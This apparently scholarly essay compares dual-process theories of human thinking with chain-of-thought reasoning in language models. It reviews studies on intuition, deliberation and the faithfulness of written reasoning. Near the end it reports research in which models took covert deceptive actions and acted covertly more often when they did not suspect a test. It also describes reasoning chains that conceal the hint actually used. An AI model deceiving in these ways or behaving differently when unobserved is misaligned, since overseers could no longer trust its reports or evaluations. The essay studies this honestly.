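Kaj Sotala reaches a similar view in the blog post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*. To calculate 17 × 24, a person might start with 10 × 24 = 240, which comes almost automatically, like 2 + 2. The person holds 240 in working memory while finding 7 × 24 = 168, then adds the two to get 408. Sotala analyses ten of Kahneman's examples of System 2 in this way. When people count the letter *a* on a page, for example, they recognise each one intuitively and keep the count in working memory.

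On Sotala's account, however, human deliberation combines intuitive processes with a memory store and rules for deciding which process to use next, and the store and rules may belong only to deliberation. In a language model, the text serves as the store and the network itself chooses the next step. A chain of thought is therefore a purer case of one process repeated than human deliberation is on this account.

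*Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis of brain scans that found no clear distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 thinking. The paper suggests that both may use the same circuits, which fits poorly with the older scans that Evans and Stanovich relied on. But it still proposes two kinds of processing. In its model, Type 1 continuously adjusts neural activity to satisfy certain equations, while Type 2 changes which equations must be satisfied. The same circuits can therefore carry out two kinds of process, and so can a language model's shared parameters.

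### The analogy in reverse

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to explain human thinking, the reverse of what most writers do. It treats a person as having something like a language model in the brain, which continues patterns learned from culture and experience. In this account, intuition is an immediate answer or a short chain of thought, and deliberation is a long one. The paper builds on a 2007 proposal by Cunningham and Zelazo that the same neural connections produce both, and that the two differ in how much time and reflection a person gives to the task.

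On this theory, the bat-and-ball problem makes two continuations likely. One is "10 cents", and the other starts by writing down an equation. Leibo and colleagues measure the conflict between them as entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the possible continuations and *p* is the probability of each. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, *H* is about 0.47. If both have 0.5, *H* is 1, its maximum for two options. People experience high entropy as uncertainty, and many have learned to respond by thinking in steps until one answer stands out. This learned response is what psychologists call System 2. It is a habit, much like showing one's working in an exam.

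The theory also explains the effect of memory tasks. A person rehearsing digits keeps bringing them back to mind, which interrupts a long chain of thought but leaves short ones largely intact. The theory also explains why practice can make correct answers intuitive, as De Neys suspects. After enough repetition, the brain stores a sequence of steps as a single pattern. Leibo and colleagues therefore reject the idea that serial thinking is always effortful.

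If deliberation is just another learned pattern, it can also follow a person's biases. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were good with numbers misread data that conflicted with their political views. The popular account, in which System 2 corrects System 1, does not easily explain this result.

So far the theory's main achievement is to reinterpret old experiments. Leibo and colleagues write that it captures the difference between fast and slow thinking "by construction". Its explanation of memory tasks also depends on a limit that language models lack. Rehearsing digits disrupts people because they can keep only a little in mind at once, whereas a model can have a list of digits in its context without losing the rest of the text. The theory also can't support the original analogy, because modelling human deliberation on a chain of thought assumes that the two are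 alike.

### Solving problems without writing

Which problems need written steps depends on the model. In the experiment by Vankov and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b hardly needed its chain of thought on most tasks, including sums and logic problems that people usually solve by deliberating. If written steps were a separate kind of processing for a particular kind of problem, we might expect the same problems to need them in every model.

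Some models can also use extra tokens that have no content. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted between 16 and 8,192 filler characters, such as spaces or full stops, into multiple-choice questions. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to use filler. The smallest model's accuracy rose by up to 12.4 percentage points, and larger models gained less. With more than 1,024 filler characters, accuracy fell to between 20 and 30 percent in almost every case, which is about what guessing would achieve with four options.

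Filler lets the network do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. The filler is the same whatever the network works out, so no result returns to the first layer. It might help a model compare several answer options at once, but it can't replace the notes about the cups. Li and colleagues use this limit to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered directly.

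The gain of 12.4 points probably overstates the benefit, because it is the best result from many combinations of character, number and model. Filler may also have helped the smallest model just by changing how the prompt looked. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were small but steady. These models are modest by current standards, so the study provides little evidence about how much the strongest ones can do before they write anything.

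### Reasoning in vectors

When a model writes a token, it discards most of what it has computed. GPT-2, an old, small language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token carries less than 16 bits. The network chooses that token from a list of 768 numbers, which takes up 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. Coconut, a method from 2024, skips the token and feeds the whole list back into the network as its next input. The model can then reason in many steps without writing any of them down.

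In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared Coconut with a design that has separate modules for System 1 and System 2. In this design, a base model reads the question, a second network (the coprocessor) reads the base model's internal results and sends back a set of vectors, and the base model then answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues improved an existing version of this design by training both networks together. As a control, they gave a single network the same number of extra vectors, learned during training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school maths problems) and ProsQA (logic questions).

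| Design | GPT-2, maths | GPT-2, logic | Qwen-3, maths | Qwen-3, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two modules, original version | 16.5 | 52.6 | 22.4 | 81.0 |
| Two modules, trained together | 31.5 | 99.0 | 38.6 | 99.5 |
| One network with extra vectors | 26.5 | 97.7 | 38.5 | 99.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 | not tested | not tested |

With Qwen-3, the single network almost exactly matched the best two-module design with half as many trainable parameters. With GPT-2, it scored five points lower on maths. On five general tests of knowledge and common sense, the two-module version of Qwen-3 averaged 49.4 percent and the single network 40.7 percent. This gap is hard to interpret because further training on ordinary text had made Qwen-3 worse at some of these tests, but the modules did have some benefit.

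Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether the coprocessor's vectors did different jobs. After general training, the main directions of variation in one vector accounted on average for almost 99 percent of the variation in any other, so the vectors were largely redundant. A penalty for overlap made them specialise and raised accuracy from 51.1 to 62.6 percent on a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24, but it didn't help with school maths and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Giving a system two modules evidently doesn't ensure that it develops two kinds of processing.

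Giving these models more vectors rarely improved their reasoning. This may be because the two-module design always uses three passes, so extra vectors add width but not depth. But Coconut runs another pass for each vector, and its accuracy also dipped with more vectors. Greater depth makes longer reasoning possible, but a model still has to learn to use that depth. These experiments used models with well under a billion parameters and tested whether a separate module helps, not whether one network contains two mechanisms. Coda-Forno and colleagues don't think they have refuted the two-system idea.

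Coconut shows that a model can reason in steps without words. If the serial-computation account is right, the steps help because each result returns to the start of the network, and text is only one way to return it.

### Supposing without believing

Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by two features, working memory and cognitive decoupling. Repeating a process through text gives a model something like working memory, but cognitive decoupling is harder to find.

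A model can write "Suppose the ball costs 30 cents", find that the total is too high and drop the idea, which looks like decoupling. Text is more reliable than human memory in this respect, because the model can't change the original question while it tries out an answer.

A model using chain-of-thought has no built-in way to keep suppositions apart from facts. Both are tokens in the same text, and every later pass through the network can draw on both. Only words like "suppose" mark the difference, and the network has to learn what they imply. Tree of Thoughts separates its candidates more firmly, because a program outside the network keeps each line of reasoning in a separate text. Human decoupling, the ability to keep suppositions separate from beliefs, is also imperfect. People sometimes accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion.

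An experimenter could test for decoupling by adding a supposition about a number to a model's chain of thought, followed by a rejection of it, and then asking an unrelated question with a numerical answer. If the answers drift towards the rejected number, the model has not kept the supposition separate. The experimenter could also test whether the model draws correct conclusions from a supposition that contradicts what it learned in training. If a model passed both tests with a chain of thought but failed them when it answered immediately, that would be better evidence for two kinds of processing than any difference in length.

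## Are first answers intuitive errors, and does longer reasoning correct them?

If longer reasoning corrects intuitive errors, a model's immediate mistakes should be the tempting ones, and the same model should avoid them when it reasons first. Nye and colleagues saw tempting mistakes in GPT-3, but they tried only a handful of prices in the bat-and-ball problem, too few to show how common the pattern was or whether it would last.

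### Two hundred new traps

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, by Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski, tested immediate answers on a larger scale. Models had probably seen the original puzzles in training, so the researchers used 200 new ones, 50 each of four types.

The first type copies the bat-and-ball problem: a potato and a camera cost 1.40 dollars together, and the potato costs 1 dollar more than the camera. The second type tempts people to complete a pattern. If 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4? "4 hours" comes to mind, but each person still needs 7 hours to make a jacket. The third type involves doubling, like Frederick's lily pads. The last type is semantic illusions, questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. When a model accepted the false assumption, the researchers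 asked it about the fact separately, and they counted the original answer as intuitive only if the model answered this second question correctly.

They gave the problems to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to 455 people.

| Who answered | Arithmetic problems: right | Arithmetic problems: tempting answer | Semantic illusions: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| **GPT-3 (text-davinci-003)** | 5% | 80% | 18% |
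| **ChatGPT-3.5** | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| **ChatGPT-4** | 96% | 0% | 88% |

The tempting answer made up less than 5 percent of responses from the earliest and smallest models. Many of their other responses made little sense, such as "a lot" when the question asked for a number of days. The share of tempting answers rose to 21 percent in a mid-sized GPT-3 and to between 70 and 90 percent in the largest versions. Evidently, a model has to understand a question fairly well before the wording can mislead it.

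The first half of the correction claim was true for GPT-3, whose mistakes came from the wording of the problems. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, removed the misleading features. Without the phrase "more than", GPT-3 solved all the bat-and-ball-type problems. It solved 98 percent of the doubling problems once they no longer mentioned doubling, and 86 percent of the pattern problems when a changed number broke the pattern. Frederick's banana-and-bagel problem had shown the same effect of wording in people.

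### Better intuitions or familiar puzzles?

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out some reasoning before they answered. To test whether this explained their accuracy, the researchers told them to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. ChatGPT-4 still got 88 percent of the arithmetic problems right, about 7 percentage points fewer than before, and gave the intuitive but wrong answer to 10 percent. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed. Written reasoning corrected some intuitive errors, but the models didn't need it for most of their correct answers.

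The newer models may have had better intuitions, as De Neys believes able people do. Or their training data may have included so many puzzles of this kind that they had learned how to solve them. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski showed how quickly a model can learn this by giving GPT-3 solved examples before each problem. Its accuracy on the pattern problems rose from 2 to 92 percent after two examples. Accuracy reached 92 percent on the doubling problems after seven examples, and 78 percent on the bat-and-ball type after 30.

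All three types of problem can be solved with shortcuts that don't require understanding why they work. A model can repeat the number of hours, subtract one day from the total, or subtract the price difference from the total and halve the result. The researchers think ChatGPT's training probably included enough similar problems for it to learn these rules. They find this explanation less convincing for semantic illusions, which have no common formula. OpenAI has published too little about the training to settle the question.

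The two explanations overlap, since De Neys thinks people also get their good intuitions from practice. They still predict different responses to a problem that looks familiar but lacks the usual trick. Someone who understands the trick will notice that it is missing, while someone who has only learned to expect it will apply it anyway.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* with 30 riddles from the internet and an altered version of each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered both versions with their reasoning modes switched off.

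| Who answered | Real riddles: right | Altered riddles: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Nine models** | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| **100 people** | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none. Memorization seems to be part of the reason. Given the first 40 percent of each original riddle, the models could continue up to 43 percent of them almost word for word. When a model had memorized a riddle well, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

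So models still make intuitive errors, but for a different reason than people do. People tend to give the literal answer because it takes less work, while models tend to produce whatever usually follows that kind of text, which after a riddle is a clever twist. On the bat-and-ball problem, both tendencies happened to lead to the same wrong number, so GPT-3 looked more human than it was.

A few of the altered riddles, such as "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?", are strange enough that a reader might reasonably suspect a trick. But the models looked for tricks less often in the altered riddles than in the real ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that there was none. The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped, because none of the models reasoned before answering.

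### Repairing a bad start

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski also tried to make GPT-3 reason by adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem". Tempting answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, but right answers rose only from 5 to 28 percent, because GPT-3 often replaced the tempting answer with another mistake, mostly by choosing a poor method or carrying out a good one badly. The prompt also hinted at which method to use. When Hagendorff and Fabi tried the more general "Let's think step by step", tempting answers fell only from 87 to 71 percent.

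Later models reason much better, but not necessarily because they often recover from bad starts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how promising a response is at each step by having the model finish it many times from that point and counting the right answers. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were promising at every step rose from 24 to 61 percent. Nearly all of this gain came from responses that would otherwise never have become promising. Recoveries partway through a response contributed little. Larger models had the same kind of advantage over smaller ones.

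This resembles De Neys's finding that people who end with the right answer usually had it at the start. But the paper goes too far in describing such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, because a promising first step may mean only that the model can carry out the remaining steps reliably. An observer could predict that someone good at long multiplication will almost certainly get 17 × 24 right, but that person still has to do the multiplication. The finding is evidence against the view that a chain of thought starts with an intuitive mistake and later corrects it, but it doesn't show how much the chain contributes when nothing goes wrong.

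### Policies with surprising results

If longer reasoning corrects intuitions, it should help most where intuition is wrong. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested this on 40 public policies whose effects economists and other social scientists have measured. Some of these effects are what most people would expect, but others are surprising. For example, when Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents for arriving late, more parents arrived late.

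GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered the 40 cases ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. One prompt asked only for the answer, and another asked the model to think step by step about causes and alternative explanations. In 14 cases the models had to accept or reject a hypothesis, and they were almost always right. In the other 26 they had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy.

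On these harder cases, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points when the result was obvious and by 13.8 points when it was counter-intuitive. Without reasoning, the models were right about 70 percent of the time on the counter-intuitive cases, so reasoning removed a little under half of their errors. On the obvious cases, He's averages imply that it removed at least 87 percent of their errors. He suspects that the first step of a chain often adopts the intuitive belief and that later steps only partly overcome it.

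The same averages imply that without reasoning, the models got between 70 and 73 percent of the obvious cases right, hardly better than on the counter-intuitive ones. This is a problem for the explanation, because if intuition had determined their immediate answers, they should have done far better on the obvious cases, where intuition is correct.

The form of the question may explain some of the errors. The question is about what would have happened without the policy, so a model has to work out the policy's effect and then reverse it. If it works out that the fines made parents later but doesn't reverse the effect, it will answer "increase". It will give the same wrong answer if it assumes that fines make people punctual and does reverse the effect. When the true answer was an increase, 72 percent of the errors were answers of "decrease", and either mistake could have produced them. Step-by-step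 reasoning would be good at preventing a failure to reverse the effect, which has nothing to do with intuition.

The two gains are also based on very few cases, only 13 obvious and 8 counter-intuitive. Working alone, He decided which results were counter-intuitive, then asked three people to predict the outcomes. Their agreement was weak, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each of them predicted at least 25 of the 40 outcomes correctly, so each must have got at least six right among the 21 that He had labelled counter-intuitive. The two hardest cases for the models were the daycare fines and a set of American laws on carrying concealed guns, whose effect on crime researchers still dispute.

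The models' accuracy also varied widely. Across all five prompts, GPT-5.2 was right on 94.5 percent of the harder counter-intuitive trials and GPT-4.1 on 43.2 percent. The study's results give reason to doubt that reasoning is especially good at overcoming intuition, but they don't establish a general weakness in reasoning models. The comparison tested only reasoning that came from a prompt, and training may teach a model to question its first step more often.

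### When thinking makes people worse

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether chain of thought also harms models on six of these tasks.

In one task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to decide whether a new string follows them too. People can often sense which strings belong without being able to explain why, and trying to explain can make them less accurate. GPT-4o got 87.5 percent right when it answered directly and 64.4 percent with a chain of thought. Guessing would give 50 percent. The chain of thought must therefore have changed at least 26 percent of GPT-4o's right answers to wrong ones, and more if it corrected any wrong answers. Most of the other models lost between 2 and 9 percentage points, while Claude 3.5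 Sonnet showed no reliable change.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did even worse, scoring 57.7 percent on a subset of the problems, compared with 94 percent for GPT-4o answering directly. Reasoning may not account for the whole gap, because Liu and colleagues couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning and had to compare two different models.

A chain of thought also hurt performance on two other tasks. With it, all six models tested were worse at recognising a face among similar ones. Models also needed up to 331 percent more rounds of practice to learn labels that follow a simple rule with exceptions, probably because they kept returning to the rule.

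On the remaining three tasks, reasoning had no consistent effect or helped. Liu and colleagues suggest a reason for each:

| Task | Why thinking may hurt people | Why models may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that statements contradict each other | Explaining how they could all be true hides the contradiction | Models have read a lot of formal logic |
| Judging how far a glass can tilt before water spills | Imagining the movement works better than words | Models have no such imagery to lose |
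| Choosing between options with many features | Working memory is too small | The whole list stays in the context |

These explanations are plausible, and Liu and colleagues had expected some of the differences before they ran the experiments. The successful predictions all involve tasks for which language is a poor tool. A person who describes a face loses details that words don't capture, and so does a model. This helps predict where a chain of thought will do harm, but the prediction depends on the limits of language, so it would work equally well if people had only one system.

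Three matches out of six are also hard to judge without knowing how often chains of thought hurt performance on tasks chosen at random. The result would be impressive if they hurt on one task in ten, but close to what chance would produce if they hurt on a third.

### Does more reasoning lower accuracy?

A more general worry is that models think for too long. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), many studies find that accuracy rises, peaks and then falls as chains get longer. Problem difficulty could explain some of this pattern. Hard problems lead to both longer chains and more wrong answers, so long chains would be associated with errors even if every extra token helped. To show that length itself lowers accuracy, an experimenter has to vary how much a model reasons about the same problem.

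In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how long models reasoned about what characters in a story believe. Questions in their hardest test involve up to four levels of belief, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan will look for a pumpkin. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent on this test at low reasoning effort and 69.3 percent at high effort. A small Qwen model's score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent when the researchers cut off its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. On two easier tests, o3's effort setting made almost no difference.

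Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning backfires on complex social problems, but a limit on output length may be a simpler explanation for their results. Where they could, they capped the models' output at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. The wrong answers from DeepSeek's R1 were concentrated among responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some may have been cut off before they reached an answer. The cap could also explain why stopping the Qwen model early and demanding an answer helped and, if it applied to o3, why that model did worse at high effort.

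They also found that R1's score rose from 54.9 to 69.1 percent when they removed the list of possible answers. With the list, R1 often went through the options looking for reasons to accept one, instead of following the story from the beginning. The problem was how R1 reasoned, and a chain of the same length might have worked well if it had followed the story.

Comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning give mixed results. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really meant, but hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on some tricks of wording, where the model could reason its way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested simple operations on strings of letters, such as recognising palindromes. One model did worse with thinking when given a single example, while for another thinking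 made practically no difference on four of the tasks. By contrast, *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that thinking lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models on easy questions, and that it mainly made their answers slower.

*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) treats such results as support for the analogy. It discusses experiments in which ordinary models beat reasoning models on the simplest puzzles, and compares this to how people perform a practised skill worse when they think about it. The formula for accuracy after reasoning suggests a simpler explanation. Easy problems leave few wrong answers to correct, so any process that sometimes makes mistakes would show this pattern.

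### Changing which influence works

Many decisions have no right answer, but a model making them can still be easier or harder to influence. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 AI agents buy groceries in a simulated online shop. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half of them with reasoning off and half with high reasoning effort. They chose between two products in each of six categories.

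The shop preselected one product for some agents, and for others it labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. Psychologists class the first nudge as automatic, because people can go along with it without thinking, and the second as reflective, because it works only if people take in the information. The experimenters nudged half the agents towards one set of products and half towards the other, so agents that ignored the nudge would choose the nudged product about half the time.

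| Nudge | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning therefore reduced the influence of the preselected product and slightly increased the influence of the satisfaction label. Halimeh and colleagues had predicted both effects from dual-process theory, which makes this one of the more impressive uses of the analogy. They conclude that reasoning changes which influences affect agents but doesn't make agents more robust.

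However, the effects varied widely between models. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84 to 48 percent, so the nudge stopped working altogether. The satisfaction label gained influence mainly in the smaller models, and the average gain was only two points because almost every agent already followed the label.

Following the label is also probably not a mistake. An agent choosing between two cartons of milk, without knowing its owner's taste, has good reason to pick the one that customers liked better. It has much less reason to pick one because it was preselected. On this reading, reasoning made the agents pay more attention to information and less to page layout, which fits the correction claim. Showing that reasoning makes agents more gullible would require a different experiment, with satisfaction labels they had reason to distrust.

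### Training a model toward either style

The studies so far switch reasoning on and off in finished models. *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to prefer either intuitive or deliberate answers, using 2,000 questions with one answer of each kind. For a question about whether a fasting diet works, the intuitive answer cites slim celebrities, while the deliberate one raises questions about evidence and long-term health. The two kinds of answer averaged about 82 and 84 tokens, so the training couldn't simply teach the models to write more or less.

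They then trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer either the intuitive answers or the deliberate ones, and tested them on other kinds of problems. The deliberate versions did better at arithmetic. On one set of addition and subtraction problems, Llama's score rose from 82 to about 90 percent, though on several other sets the gain was less than two points. The intuitive versions did better on common-sense questions, but beat the original models by less than 1.5 points. Most of their lead came from the deliberate versions scoring below the originals, by as much as 8.6 points in one case.

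Surprisingly, answers about diets and travel deals affected the models' arithmetic. Perhaps the models learned a general habit of hedging and elaborating, which helps when a problem has several steps but hurts when the obvious answer is right. The deliberate versions did use words like "might" and "possibly" more often, and wrote more when asked for their final answer.

Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven versions on mixtures of the two styles. As the share of deliberate answers increased, accuracy steadily rose on arithmetic and fell on common sense. This fits a difference of degree better than two kinds of processing. But changing the training mixture gradually would probably change the model's behaviour gradually in either case.

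Training can also turn slow answers into fast ones. *Thinker* (2025) divides each maths problem into stages. The model gives a quick answer, checks it, reasons at length if the answer was wrong, and then writes a short summary of the solution. Leaving out the summaries lowered the accuracy of a small model's quick answers from 26.8 to 24.8 percent. The effect is modest, but it resembles the way the search improved the network in the Hex program. It also suggests why a model's visible corrections could become rarer as it improves, since it may learn to get problems right the first time that it once had to work out.

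### Reasoning about written rules

The claim that longer reasoning corrects first answers matters for safety because some developers rely on reasoning to prevent harmful behaviour. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to recall written rules and apply them in its chain of thought before it answers. Earlier methods used such rules mainly to judge a model's answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples.

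In the first stage of training, a reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes a chain of thought that refers to them. A second model, which also has the rules, discards poor examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules rewards good answers. The developers hide the chain of thought from the judge because they don't want to reward reasoning for merely looking good.

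"Deliberative Alignment: Reasoning Enables Safer Language Models" describes training a model to recall safety rules and reason about them before it answers. In one example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for a payment method for an adult website that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people commit crimes, and refuses. A model that answered at once might have agreed without recognizing that the request was harmful. OpenAI's o1, which was trained this way, resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o did, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. More time to reason improved its resistance further but made little difference on some other safety tests.

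That last result is the best evidence here that longer reasoning corrects first answers, since it compares the same model with more and less reasoning. The comparison with GPT-4o is weaker evidence because o1 differs from it in many ways. Training may also have made o1's first answers safer, just as practice improves people's intuitions. To separate this effect from that of longer reasoning, an experimenter could make the trained model answer without any chain of thought and measure how much of the improvement remains.

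Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, used the method to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained o3 and o4-mini on a short set of principles against deception, then tested them in situations unlike those in training. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of o3's runs and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent of o4-mini's.

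The models' chains of thought often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that this suspicion itself made covert actions rarer, and that models acted covertly more often when they didn't suspect a test. They therefore couldn't rule out that suspicion explained part of the improvement. Let *s* be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, *a* its rate of covert actions in those runs, and *b* its rate in the others. The overall rate is

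*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

Suppose *a* is 2 percent and *b* is 20 percent. If training raises *s* from 40 to 90 percent and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls from 12.8 to 3.8 percent. The model looks much more honest, although it behaves as before whenever it believes the situation is real.

Suspicion could explain the whole fall for o3 only if the trained model suspected a test in almost every run. Before the training, the average rate was 13 percent, and suspicion lowers the rate, so *b* must have been at least 13 percent. If training left *b* unchanged, an overall rate of 0.4 percent means that the model was unsuspecting in at most 3 percent of its runs. The chains of thought can't give a reliable value for *s*, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. The rate that matters in ordinary use, where tests are rare, is *b*.

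## Do the written reasons produce the answer?

Anyone who reads a chain of thought to learn why a model gave its answer relies on the openness claim. The early history of dual-process theories of reasoning counts against that claim. Evans and Stanovich trace these theories to the 1970s, and one of the first, which Evans and Peter Wason published in 1975, was meant to explain why people's stated reasons did not seem to have produced their choices.

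### Four cards

In Wason's selection task, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The puzzle is to work out which cards you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3 too. Lucas (2007) reports in a thesis that fewer than 10 percent of people choose correctly. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* cites results from 1971 for a version with vowels and even numbers. About 45 percent of people chose the two cards mentioned in the rule, 35 percent chose only the vowel, and 4 percent were right.

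Wason first thought that people were trying to prove the rule true. To test this, Evans and a colleague added a "not" to the rule, so that it read "if a card has an A on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other." People looking for confirmation should now have chosen the A and the 7. Most still chose the A and the 3, the cards that the rule mentions. Psychologists call this tendency matching bias. The A and the 3 happen to be the right answer under the new rule, because only a card with an A and a 3 would break it.

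Wason and Evans gave people both rules and asked them to justify their choices.

| Rule | Cards people tended to choose | Correct cards | Reasons people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If A, then 3** | A and 3 | A and 7 | They were trying to prove the rule |
| **If A, then not 3** | A and 3 | A and 3 | They were trying to disprove the rule |

If the reasons had produced the choices, people who saw the need to disprove the second rule should also have tried to disprove the first, by turning over the 7. Wason and Evans concluded that an unconscious matching bias had determined people's choices, and that people then thought of reasons to justify those choices.

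In 1976 Evans and Wason gave separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and were generally very confident in them. This shows how easily people can justify a wrong answer, but it may not apply to people explaining an answer they chose themselves, since these participants were justifying one they had been told was correct.

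The selection task isn't always so hard. Lucas describes a version in which people imagine they are police officers checking that anyone who drinks beer is over 19. Most correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. *Reason and less* notes that people can typically explain their choices in such familiar versions. By contrast, it notes that an employer choosing between two similar applicants will often prefer the more attractive one and then cite qualifications. A person's explanation can therefore be right in one case and wrong in another, and the person may not be able to tell the difference.

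### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many such cases in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

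In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants explained a choice they hadn't made. This rules out a defence still open to the shoppers, who might have honestly reported what they noticed, such as a softer feel, without knowing that position had influenced it. The experimenters showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, they used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once on only 13 percent of these trials. The total was no more than 26 percent even when it included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Some people gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as liking the earrings when the woman they had picked wore none.

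Psychologists call this choice blindness. The experiment shows that people can explain a choice fluently and specifically without remembering what caused it, and without noticing that they don't remember. Most people have little at stake in such a choice, though, and the result doesn't show that stated reasons are always invented. Someone who works out 17 × 24 aloud and forgets to carry a digit will usually get the wrong product, which is good evidence that the spoken steps matter.

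Mercier and Sperber argue that people evolved to reason in order to persuade others and evaluate others' arguments, not to find the truth on their own. They also deny that a separate reasoning system exists. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises their view that reasoning is itself intuitive inference applied to reasons, and that the biases psychologists blame on intuition come from reasoning.

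Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory of reasoning predicts that people will check other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. Later, the experimenters showed them one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. Among the people who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their original answer was wrong.

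Chuma and colleagues extend the theory to language models, which they regard as the justifying side of human reason without the evaluation that normally keeps it in check. This is only a comparison. People in these experiments gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before the answer and uses it as input, so the chain could at least be among the causes of the answer.

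### Needed and honest

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the answer. A model may need its chain to get an answer right, but this doesn't make the chain faithful.

| | The chain reports what settled the answer | The chain leaves it out or misreports it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model needs the chain** | It multiplies 17 by 24 in steps and uses each result | It adds up two suppliers' charges correctly, then picks one because the manager likes it, and cites reliable delivery |
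| **The model doesn't need the chain** | It writes that it recognises a famous puzzle and gives the known answer | It takes the answer from a hint and writes a derivation that never mentions the hint |

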